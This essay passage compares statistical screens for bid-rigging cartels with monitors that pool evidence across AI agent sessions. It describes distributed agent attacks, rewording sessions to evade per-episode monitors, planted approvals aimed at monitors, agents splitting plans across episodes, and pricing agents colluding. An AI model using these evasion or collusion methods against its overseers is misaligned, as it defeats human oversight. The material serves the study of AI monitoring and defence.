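In the invented tenders above, the second-lowest bid becomes 0.18 in the competitive case and 0.67 in the rigged one. The team plotted the suspects' rescaled bids against each other, one pair of firms at a time. Two competing firms should sometimes both have rescaled bids near zero on the same job. These six firms almost never did, and none of their losing bids fell much below 0.4. The two firms in each pair also appeared to have covered for each other about equally often.

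A weakness of this method is that tenders with few bidders exceed the relative-distance cut-off of 1 more easily. If bids are evenly spaced, the relative distance is 1.41 with three bidders, 1 with four and 0.77 with five. About four-fifths of the flagged tenders were ones to which the canton had invited a limited number of firms, usually four or five. Imhof and colleagues tested for this and found that the number of bids was related to both screens, but that the relation vanished once they removed the 80 flagged tenders. However, they had selected those tenders for their extreme values, so removing them would weaken the relation whatever its cause. A better defense of the method is that tenders in the suspicious region had about as many bidders as tenders elsewhere, so small tenders alone should not have made the flags cluster there.

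COMCO's secretariat used the study to open a case against the firms on April 15, 2013, and raided offices the next day. Two companies, Implenia and Walo, then confessed in return for leniency. In July 2016 COMCO ruled against eight firms and imposed about 5 million francs in fines, though Implenia paid nothing because it had confessed first. According to the Swiss contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), every firm the screen had identified turned out to be guilty. The investigation also exposed two cartel members the screen had missed, one because it had never bid in the tenders the team examined and the other because it had bid too seldom to stand out.

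But the screen was late. Hagedorn had stopped exchanging information with the others in mid-2009, nearly four years before the raids. An authority can still punish a cartel after it has ended, but an overseer of AI agents would usually want to stop a plan before it succeeds.

Investigators also had evidence beyond the statistics. They seized roughly 90 project lists and Hagedorn's records of who had received protection, and they questioned the firms. When Hagedorn appealed, the main dispute over numbers was about COMCO's calculation, made after the raids, that the cartel had a "success rate" of 77 percent (149 of 193 projects). Economists working for Hagedorn and three other firms could not reproduce this figure and got 71.5 percent. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht found that COMCO had explained its figure badly enough to breach Hagedorn's right to be heard. It considered the breach minor because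 COMCO had given a better explanation during the appeal, but it told COMCO to present its calculations more clearly in future. The court upheld the finding of collusion but cut Hagedorn's main fine from between 2.3 and 2.5 million francs to between 1.3 and 1.5 million, mostly because the appeal had taken nine years. The case has since gone to the Federal Supreme Court.

That court made pooled evidence more useful in the spring of 2026, when it ruled on the Engadin builders. It held that firms can be party to an overall agreement to coordinate their conduct in a market, and that once COMCO has proved such an agreement, it need not prove each rigged tender, as Bär & Karrer explain. The proof in that case was that the firms met regularly to discuss strategy, habitually either bid jointly or covered for each other, and had indisputably coordinated prices in 13 tenders.

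### Combining many screens

The cut-offs in the St. Gallen study came from two earlier cartels and a good deal of judgment. In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019), Martin Huber and David Imhof used an algorithm to set them instead. They took tenders from exposed Swiss cartels, where investigators knew which tenders the firms had rigged, and calculated a set of screens for each. These included the coefficient of variation, the relative distance, the percentage gap between the two lowest bids, the difference between the highest and lowest bids, and the skewness, which measures how lopsided the bids are. The algorithm learned from some of the tenders which combinations of values were associated with collusion, and Huber and Imhof then tested it on the rest.

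One of their methods, the lasso, gives each screen a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(rigged) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *wₖsₖ*))),

where *s*₁ to *sₖ* are the values of the screens. It chooses the weights that best fit the known cases, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful screens to exactly zero, so the method discards them. Huber and Imhof also averaged the predictions of several other algorithms, including a random forest. This is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. A tree might first split the tenders by whether the coefficient of variation is below 4 percent, and then split the low group by relative distance. The forest's prediction is the average over all its trees. Unlike the lasso, it can learn that a high relative distance matters only when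 the bids are also close together.

A bid from an honest outsider can distort all of these screens. Suppose a sixth firm, which knows nothing of the cartel, bids 140 in the rigged tender above. The coefficient of variation rises from 2.8 to 5.1 percent, and the relative distance falls from 4.6 to 1.05. The loosest test in the St. Gallen study would barely flag the tender, and the stricter ones would miss it, even though the cartel's own bids haven't changed.

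Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, address this problem by calculating the screens for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. The algorithm then receives the mean, median, lowest and highest value of each screen across the groups. In the example, one of the groups of four that leave out the outsider has bids of 120, 127, 128 and 129. Its relative distance is 7, so the highest value reveals the cartel even though the tender as a whole looks unremarkable.

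Wallimann and colleagues tested their method on the Ticino data by adding simulated honest bids to the rigged tenders. With three such bids per tender, the original pair of fixed cut-offs did no better than chance at telling rigged tenders from honest ones, while their method classified 77 to 86 percent of tenders correctly across the simulations. On real tenders from See-Gaster and Graubünden where outsiders had bid, their method did worse as the share of outsiders grew. They suggest that cartel members sometimes bid more aggressively when they faced outsiders, which regrouping the bids could not correct for.

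Grouping matters for AI oversight as well. If only five of a thousand episodes belong together, a statistic calculated over all thousand would be diluted, as it would be in a tender with many bidders outside the cartel. But the number of possible groups rises fast. A tender with ten bids has 210 groups of four, whereas a thousand episodes have more than 41 billion, so an overseer would need some way to link related episodes before testing groups.

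Machine-learning screens also need known cases of collusion to learn from. Huber and Imhof could train their algorithms because COMCO, the Swiss competition authority, had already exposed cartels and knew which tenders they had rigged. In its contribution to the OECD, COMCO acknowledges that screening works less well in sectors where it has never opened an investigation, because it cannot tell what collusion looks like there. Overseers of AI agents today likewise cannot tell what it looks like when an agent splits its own plan across episodes.

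### Which authorities use screens

Many authorities keep their screening quiet for fear that cartels will adapt, so it is hard to say how common it is. According to the OECD, 15 of the 27 authorities in a 2016 survey reported doing some. Authorities have become more interested in screening partly because fewer cartel members are coming forward to seek leniency. Leniency applications fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

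Brazil has gone furthest in building cases from data. Its competition authority, CADE, launched a screening system called Cérebro in 2014. CADE's summary in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) describes an investigation opened in 2016 solely on the basis of Cérebro's results. CADE used two models, one based on Benford's law, which predicts how often each leading digit should occur, and one based on entropy, a measure of disorder. The models flagged 16 companies as suspicious, which had taken part in 4,400 tenders. Police searched 14 companies in 2020, and CADE then opened proceedings against 42 companies and 43 individuals. As in See-Gaster, the screen found only part of the group, and the searches came before the formal accusations.

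Denmark's competition authority has developed Bid Viewer, a tool that combines individual screens, machine learning and an analysis of how particular companies bid against each other. The authority shares code and data with its counterparts in other countries. That could help with the shortage of known cartels to train models on, though a model trained on Swiss road builders may not work well for Danish ones.

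Tender data is one of several sources that can prompt the European Commission to open an investigation, along with whistleblowers, market monitoring and tips from other agencies. In the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), the Commission reports that about half of its cartel cases in recent years began with a leniency application and that it opened the rest on its own initiative. It does not say how many of the cases it opened itself came from screens.

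In the UK, the CMA has built a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool and tested it with government departments. By September 2026 these pilots had begun to produce leads for live investigations, but the CMA had not announced a completed case that started from such a lead. The main obstacle is that British public bodies do not routinely record losing bids in a consistent, machine-readable form. Without the losing bids, an authority cannot calculate either the coefficient of variation or the relative distance. The CMA wants the government to make public bodies collect and keep every bid. It says Spain, Portugal, South Korea and Brazil already require this and have systems for analyzing the bids.

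Other governments are changing the law to give their authorities access to procurement data. Germany has proposed legislation, and Ireland's competition authority expected new screening powers before the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Irish law enabling procurement-data screening expected this year, watchdog says* (2026). Even Switzerland, where the records exist, does not screen systematically. In 2022 many procurement offices still supplied the records on paper, and COMCO's three to five economists for screening all had other duties. COMCO therefore used the screen mainly to check suspicions that buyers or customers had already raised.

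## The case for pooling evidence: monitors that read across an AI's sessions

A monitor that pools evidence about AI agents usually has to link sessions before it can compare them, which a screen for rigged bids does not have to do. Researchers published three designs in 2026. One links sessions by topic, another links them by user account, and the third takes sessions that are already linked and tries to read them well. The researchers tested all three on human misuse of agents, often with language models playing the human. None of the tests involved an agent that split up its own plan.

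### Clio, the periodic version

Anthropic was already pooling conversations in 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool the company built to find patterns across millions of them. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. A second model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and a summary. An analyst can then browse the clusters without reading the conversations themselves. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

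In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Some of the abusers had varied their wording enough to get past simple text matching, but Clio still grouped their requests by meaning.

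Like the St. Gallen screen, Clio picked out groups before anyone suspected their members, but the groups it found were large and repetitive. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, however serious, and that it may miss misuse spread subtly over requests to different models. Five sessions on five different topics would probably land in five clusters, each full of innocent conversations. Clio also processes conversations in batches, so an attack may be over before an analyst sees the cluster. A member of staff must then review the accounts before Anthropic punishes anyone.

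### Linking requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to link sessions while an attack is still under way. They first built a test attack in which a supervising model receives a hacking exercise and gives narrow jobs to sub-agents, which work in separate sessions under separate accounts. The supervising model presents each job as ordinary engineering, and the monitor sees only the sub-agents.

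The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that solved none of the ten exercises by itself. It solved 37 percent when it gave disguised jobs to sub-agents running the stronger GPT-5.2, which were not told the goal. It solved 40 percent when it did not disguise the jobs, so the disguise seems to have lowered its success rate only slightly. When it could split the work further, among twenty sub-agents instead of ten, its success rate fell to 20 percent. Ten exercises are too few to measure these rates precisely.

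The monitor's first stage is an ordinary per-episode monitor, which gives each new request a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1. An embedding model then turns the request and the conversation so far into a vector *e*. The system compares *e* with the center *cⱼ* of every existing cluster, each of which may hold requests from any account, and picks the most similar:

*j*\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨*e*, *cⱼ*⟩.

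The quantity in angle brackets is larger the more alike the two vectors are. If the best match falls below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the best-matching cluster and slightly shifts that cluster's center. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates.

Usually the process stops there and the agent carries on. The system calls a second model only if the new request has a high score of its own or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions. To measure the suspicion in a cluster, it adds up the *k* highest scores:

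*s*₍₁₎ + *s*₍₂₎ + … + *s*₍ₖ₎ > *τ*.

Brown and colleagues set the threshold *τ* on separate data and also require several of the earlier requests to be at least moderately suspicious. Suppose a company refuses any request scoring above 0.9 and *τ* is 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would each pass, but their scores add up to 2.25. The second model would then read them side by side and decide whether to allow the newest one. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

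The clusters make this fast enough for live traffic. Comparing each new request with every earlier one would take longer as the records grew, but the number of clusters stays much smaller. Brown and colleagues found almost no added delay for about 99 percent of requests, because the second model rarely had to read anything.

They tested the monitor on 50 attacks hidden among innocent sessions, mostly of coding and web agents. Innocent conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one in one set of runs and a hundred to one in another. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and any refusal in an innocent conversation made that conversation a false positive.

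| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-episode | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, strict threshold | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-episode, strict threshold | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-episode, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

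Pooling helped at both levels of traffic. Recall dropped to 65.8 percent in the busier setting partly because that run used a stricter threshold, with about half as many false alarms per conversation. Holding recall near 85 percent gives a fairer comparison. The false positive rate was then roughly 3 percent with ten times as much innocent traffic and 4.3 percent with a hundred times as much, since more traffic includes more innocent requests that happen to resemble an attack. In the busier setting, the per-episode monitor produced about twice as many false alarms to match the stateful one's recall. Even the lowest rate in the table would mean refusing many innocent users at a large company.

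The per-episode monitor's 75 percent is also higher than Brown and colleagues' account of the problem would suggest. They report that in an earlier experiment, a monitor of this kind caught their attack only 20 percent of the time, although it almost always caught attacks that divided a task within one conversation. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The main test was generous in one respect, because it counted a single refusal anywhere in a long attack as a success for the monitor.

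Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters attacked it for two months. Brown and colleagues repaired the monitor in response but did not consider the problem solved. The trials also revealed an unexpected use for the design, which is detecting people who try to talk a model out of its rules. These people often retry variants of the same trick under new accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions. More text from a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

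The stateful monitor can link the parts of an attack only if they resemble one another. Brown and colleagues think that the parts of a hacking task share features because they serve the same goal, even when they are disguised. We don't know whether this would also be true if an agent divided up its own plan. The agent might hide the parts inside whatever jobs users had given it, and many instances working on one company's code would produce similar requests for innocent reasons.

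### Keeping an inventory for each user

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) link sessions by user ID and track what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests looked. They reason that anyone can wrap a request in an innocent story, but the agent's output is harder to disguise.

Experts first take each harm that the company worries about and list the components that someone would need to carry it out. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and marks every component yes or no, which gives a vector *vⱼ* of ones and zeros for session *j*. The system then combines all of a user's sessions:

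*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *vₙ*,

where ∨ means "or." A component counts as soon as the user has obtained it in any session. The system flags the user when *V* covers a set share of the components on any one list.

Suppose a list has five components, A to E, and the company's system flags any user who obtains four of them. A user obtains A and C in one session, nothing relevant in the next, C and D in a third, and E in a fourth. The inventory is then A, C, D and E, so the system flags the user, and a reviewer can check each of the four entries. The repeated C and the session with nothing relevant do not change the inventory.

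Isak and Dressman ran 1,080 trials on nine models, covering two kinds of harm, to measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker. Attempts succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26 percent when it was divided over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when it was divided over separate sessions. Among the failures, refusals were less common in separate sessions. The effect of splitting varied considerably between models, and with two of them it gained the attacker little or nothing.

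They then compared detectors on 336 scenarios. A judge that read each session alone was almost always right when it flagged someone, with a precision of 96.2 percent, but its recall was only 44.6 percent. Magnet's recall was 75.0 percent. Isak and Dressman summarize performance with F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

Magnet scored 84.0 percent, against 61.0 percent for the per-session judge. These results imply that Magnet's precision was about 95 percent, so it gained 30 points of recall with almost no loss of precision. But the test set was balanced between attacks and innocent histories, and precision would be much lower in traffic where attackers are rare.

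The inventory may account for only a small part of the gain. A third detector picked the 20 messages from a user's history that most resembled the listed harms and gave them to a model for a single verdict. Its recall was 72.0 percent and its F1 was 81.8 percent, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. Magnet, with its inventory, lost less recall when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the third detector's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent, because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent. Adding ordinary innocent sessions had little effect on any of the detectors.

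Magnet can find only harms whose components an expert has already written down. Isak and Dressman compare this to security software that recognizes known attacks by their signatures. They tested Magnet on two harms they had chosen and broken into parts themselves, so the test could not measure how well it performs on a plan nobody foresaw.

The method also depends on the user ID. If someone spreads the work over five accounts, the result is five partial inventories, which may all stay below the threshold. Isak and Dressman assume that attackers do not do this, though the 2025 espionage group used more than one account. They suggest linking accounts by payment details, device or internet address, but have not tested this.

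A monitor whose inventory only grows may also eventually flag innocent users who run many sessions. Suppose each innocent session has a 1 percent chance of yielding each of the five components, independently of the others. After ten sessions, about one innocent user in 2,600 would have four or more components. After a hundred sessions, 40 percent would. A company could let old entries expire, but then an attacker could avoid detection by waiting long enough between sessions.

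Because Magnet reads the agent's output, it could in principle detect an agent gathering components that no user had asked for. Linking sessions by user ID would be wrong in that case, since the agent's instances might be serving hundreds of different people. But merging all their sessions into one inventory would fill every list with components from innocent work.

### One long log or a short memory

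If an overseer has already linked the right sessions, the simplest approach is to give them all to one model that can read very long texts. Azarafrooz tested this with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 scenarios. In 26 of them, an outside attacker spreads an attack over several sessions, surrounded by innocent ones. Another 14 contain ordinary work, and the last 14 contain innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals before a final request. A typical attack scenario has 20 to 40 sessions. The benchmark groups the sessions in advance, so it does not test whether a monitor could find the right ones among everyone else's.

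Azarafrooz compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The per-episode version judged each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session looked wrong. The full-log version read every user message in order and gave one verdict. The third version read only a selection of the messages, kept in a memory that held up to 50.

The benchmark comes in two versions. To make the second, a stronger Claude model reworded the sessions that the per-episode judge had flagged, trying up to six times to get each one past the judge. It had to keep concrete details, such as file names and addresses, that could connect sessions. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, and the judge no longer flagged any session in 12 of the 26 attacks.

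| What the model read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary innocent scenarios flagged | Attack-like innocent scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full-log reader lost nearly half its recall when the attacks were reworded. The longest log took up less than 15 percent of the text the model could accept, so the logs were not too long for it. Azarafrooz attributes part of the loss to dilution. In six of the reworded attacks, the per-episode judge still found something wrong in at least one session. But when the same model read that session among dozens of routine ones, it apparently treated it as a minor oddity in otherwise normal work.

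The new wording also misled the full-log reader directly, although it was aimed only at the per-episode judge. The rewriter had presented the sessions as approved work, such as a scheduled test or a compliance exercise, and the reader accepted this even though the connecting details were all still there.

Even so, the full-log reader caught five of the 12 attacks that no longer looked wrong in any single session. These five are the benchmark's most direct evidence that pooling can catch what a per-episode monitor cannot. In these cases, the attack's structure, such as a series of related tool calls, remained visible however innocently each session was worded.

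The memory works by leaving out messages that look like normal business. Each agent has a short written policy describing its job, and before monitoring begins, a language model writes examples of requests that fit the policy. The system embeds them and calculates their average *μ* and a matrix *Σ* that describes how they vary. It then scores each real message *x* for surprise:

*s*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*).

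The score is high if the message is far from the average in a direction in which normal requests seldom vary. The system gives the message a weight,

*w*(*x*) = max(0, *s*(*x*) − *τ*),

and admits it to the memory only if the weight is above zero. The threshold *τ* is the score that 90 percent of the policy-abiding examples fall below. If the memory overflows, the system merges similar entries. The model finally reads what remains, from the most surprising message to the least.

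With this selection, the model caught 19 of the reworded attacks and raised fewer false alarms on innocent work that looked like an attack. The limit of 50 probably didn't cause the improvement, because no attack scenario had more than 40 messages and so the memory never filled up. The improvement must have come from dropping the unsurprising messages, from the new order, or from the instructions, which Azarafrooz had adapted to the shorter input. He lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

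The sample is also small, at 26 attacks. The 95 percent confidence interval for recall on the reworded set is about 54 to 86 percent for the memory and about 32 to 68 percent for the full log. The scenarios are synthetic, every model that read or reworded them was a version of Claude, and Azarafrooz had not tried to improve his first-draft prompts. He asks readers to treat the numbers as showing a direction, not a precise rate.

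One of the 26 attacks imitates tacit collusion. Several agents each receive part of an instruction, and only the combination looks coordinated. Neither the full-log reader nor the memory detected it in either version. Azarafrooz thinks the evidence is in how the agents relate to one another, which a ranked list of user messages does not record. One scenario proves little, and here too an outside attacker supplies the parts, but agents that coordinated their own plan without exchanging messages would pose a similar problem.

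Pooling also gives attackers a new target, because the monitor is a language model that reads text the attackers wrote. Passages that are harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor when the system joins them. In trials of the stateful monitor, testers tried to mislead the second model with fake approvals and similar planted text. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82 percent.

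### The privacy cost of pooling

A cross-episode monitor has to keep some data from past sessions, whereas a per-episode monitor can delete each session once it has judged it. Magnet could store only a row of yes-or-no entries for each user, although a record that someone has three of the five components of a weapon is itself sensitive. The stateful monitor stores suspicious passages from many people's conversations and shows them together to another model, even though most of those people may have done nothing wrong.

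Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, meaning the company did not keep their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic withdrew this option for its Fable 5 model and required 30 days of storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so analyzing each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to work with. A bank or law firm may have legal duties about who can see its records, and letting another company store them can mean changing contracts and notifying clients.

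Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new arrangement, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The company planned to introduce this in phases from the fall of 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention until it was ready. OpenAI had announced a system a month earlier that is meant to monitor for safety without keeping prompts or replies.

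Storing data with the customer should work well when the customer is the victim, as when a thief uses credentials stolen from a bank. It offers less protection if the people receiving the flags are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic also does not explain whether its systems can connect sessions in one customer's storage with sessions in another's. A monitor that cannot connect them would miss an attacker who spread a plan across several companies' stolen accounts.

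Clio shows how privacy and detection can conflict. When Anthropic uses it to research how people use Claude, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a small cluster might identify somebody. But an overseer looking for a split plan wants to find small groups of accounts. So for safety work, Tamkin and colleagues switch off this protection and the final check for private details, and let a few authorized staff trace the results back to individual accounts.

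Even the protected version may leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats. They planted their own conversations in the data and got the published summaries to reveal a target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom beforehand. The attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew.

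Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be. The question became more pressing in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Auditors hired to test the program's privacy could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published results.

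Most of these objections concern customers' data. They apply much less to agents that a company runs for its own purposes, such as those in OpenAI's cyber tests in July. OpenAI owned those transcripts and had already recorded them. A company could pool such sessions without asking any customer to give up privacy.

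## The case for prevention and informants over statistical screens

Competition authorities usually win cartel cases with documents and confessions, and mostly use statistical screens to decide where to look. Pachnou and Westrik (2023), in *Developments in Cartel Screening*, write that authorities rarely find firms guilty on a screen alone. In See-Gaster, for example, COMCO also had seized project lists and two firms' confessions. A firm that confesses can also name members that a screen misses. Some people would therefore use statistics only as support and put most of the effort into making collusion hard to keep up and profitable to betray. They expect the same approach to work on AI agents.

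### Why a cartel member confesses

Under a leniency program, the first cartel member to report the cartel and hand over evidence escapes its fine, and later ones get smaller reductions or none. For example, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price cartel to the European Commission. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes this case in a survey of ways to fight human collusion and how they might apply to AI.

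An invented example shows why a firm might confess. Firms A and B belong to a cartel that will earn each of them another €5 million if it continues. The fine is €20 million per firm, and the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding the cartel without help. The table gives A's expected payoff in millions of euros.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3 | −20 |
| A reports | 0 | −10 |

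If both stay silent, A's expected payoff is 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3. If only A reports, it pays no fine but loses the cartel's future profits. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so A's expected fine is 0.5 × 20 = 10.

A's best choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to B reporting. Silence is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 20*q* to A and reporting is worth −10*q*, so reporting is better once *q* exceeds 3/13, or about 23 percent. Reporting can therefore be the better choice even if A thinks B will probably stay silent. Without leniency, a firm that reported would pay the full €20 million, so neither firm would gain by reporting.

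Reporting would be the better choice whatever B does if the risk of detection rose above 25 percent, because silence would then be worth less than zero even if B also stayed silent. A reward of more than €3 million for the first firm to report would have the same effect.

Rewards can also go to individual employees, who may know about a cartel without profiting much from it. Some American financial regulators pay informants a share of the fines they collect, and Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that these payments bring in substantially more high-quality tips. The European Union requires its members to provide safe reporting channels and protect informants from retaliation.

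### Random audits and better tenders

An authority can also examine some cases at random, so that conspirators can't count on avoiding scrutiny by looking ordinary. If a company randomly audits 2 percent of its agents' episodes, a plan split across seven episodes has a 13 percent chance of having at least one audited, and a plan split across 50 has a 64 percent chance. Splitting a plan more finely therefore makes each part look more innocent but increases the chance that at least one is audited. The auditors would still have to recognize that part as suspicious or trace the episodes connected to it.

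Buyers can design tenders to make a cartel's agreement harder to keep. In an open auction, bidders see each other's offers, so the cartel notices at once if a member cheats and can beat its offer. With sealed bids, a member can secretly undercut the agreed winner and take the contract before the others can respond. The cartel can still punish the cheat in the next tender, so sealed bids don't always prevent collusion.

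Limits on published information serve the same purpose. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were using public announcements to signal future price increases, and got them to stop publishing non-binding price intentions. Such limits need not conflict with screening, because an authority can collect all losing bids without showing them to the bidders.

New competitors can also break up an understanding between firms. Until 2012, France's three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost brands that would take customers from their main brands. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered, all three launched such brands. Some buyers also make each bidder sign a statement that it prepared its bid independently. Firms can still talk to each other, but they are easier to prosecute if they lied in the statement.

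### Proposed counterparts for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues propose an AI counterpart for each of these measures. They describe their work as mainly conceptual and did not test all of the proposals themselves. The table compares their main proposals with the experiments available so far, most of which were run in simulations.

| Measure against human cartels | Proposed counterpart for AI agents | Evidence |
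|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids and limits on published prices | Limits on shared memory, message channels and what agents see of one another | Tested, with some success |
| New competitors | Varied models and new participants | Tested, with mixed results |
| Fines | Lower rewards or fewer permissions for agents that collude | Penalties tested, with mixed results |
| Leniency and rewards for informants | Rewards for instances that report others | Tested on agents given explicit payoffs |
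| Documentation and signed declarations | Records of training data, instructions, messages and memory use | Only proposed |
| Random audits | Random checks that reconstruct or replay agents' histories | Only proposed |

The records are meant partly to show where an agent's information came from. Two agents may act alike because they are coordinating or because they learned from the same data, and their actions alone may not show which. A log of memory use could also show that a note written in one episode was read in another three days later, which would help link the two episodes.

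### Do differences among agents prevent collusion?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas on agents that set prices. Each agent had instructions to maximize profit, and high prices emerged from their separate decisions. No human had split a harmful task among them, and they were not pursuing a hidden plan.

In the basic experiment, two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each sold a product that cost $1 to make. In every period, each copy chose a price, then saw its sales, its profit and its rival's price. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping early if the prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

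They chose what to vary with the help of a simple model. A seller can earn a large profit *π*_d for one period by undercutting its rival, but if the rival notices, a price war reduces both sellers' profits from the collusive level *π*_c to the competitive level *π*_n for good. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, and *ρ* the chance that its rival notices. The seller keeps its price high only if

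*δ* ≥ (*π*_d − *π*_c) / (*π*_d − *π*_c + *ρ*(*π*_c − *π*_n)).

Suppose the three profits are 15, 10 and 6. Then *δ* must be at least 0.56 if the rival always notices, and at least 0.83 if it notices only a quarter of the time. Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain if a seller is impatient or cannot see its rival's prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
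| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents, only one seeing its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

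The impatient agents had instructions to care only about the current period. The Q-learning program is a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error which prices are profitable. Prices never settled when it ran alongside the language model or when there were five agents, so for these two conditions the table gives the average of the lowest final prices.

The results support a narrower claim than Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that differences among agents make collusion fragile. The mixed pair's price was about halfway between those of the patient pair and the impatient pair, as expected if each impatient agent simply lowered the price. The low price in the fourth row may likewise come from the hidden data itself rather than from the difference between the agents, since no condition hid data from both. A difference in model size alone barely changed the price. The larger model set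 a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

Adding sellers also helped less than the last column suggests, because that column compares every price with the competitive price for two sellers. With five sellers, the same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31, so the five agents were still charging about 15 percent above that.

The effects were weaker when Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57 percent above the competitive price. Making one of them impatient reduced the markup to 36 percent, and hiding data from one reduced it to 42 percent. A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices far more, with two patient agents charging 29 percent below the competitive price.

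Warnings work less well on some models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, told pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was monitoring the market, and six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price. On Garra's scale, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the warning reduced the average from 0.57 to 0.24. Secretly deducting expected damages from the agents' profits reduced the average to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level reduced it to −0.37, though part of that drop came from ordinary competition for customers.

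All these studies measure prices, and *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone do not prove that agents would punish a rival for undercutting them.

### Logging, revision and veto

An overseer could also step in before an agent's price takes effect. Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* (ICML 2026) compared three kinds of oversight in a market with two sellers. The overseer either only logged the agent's decisions, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. The estimated effect on the paper's index of overpricing was −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision.

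But the ranking of the three methods varied by model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three methods.

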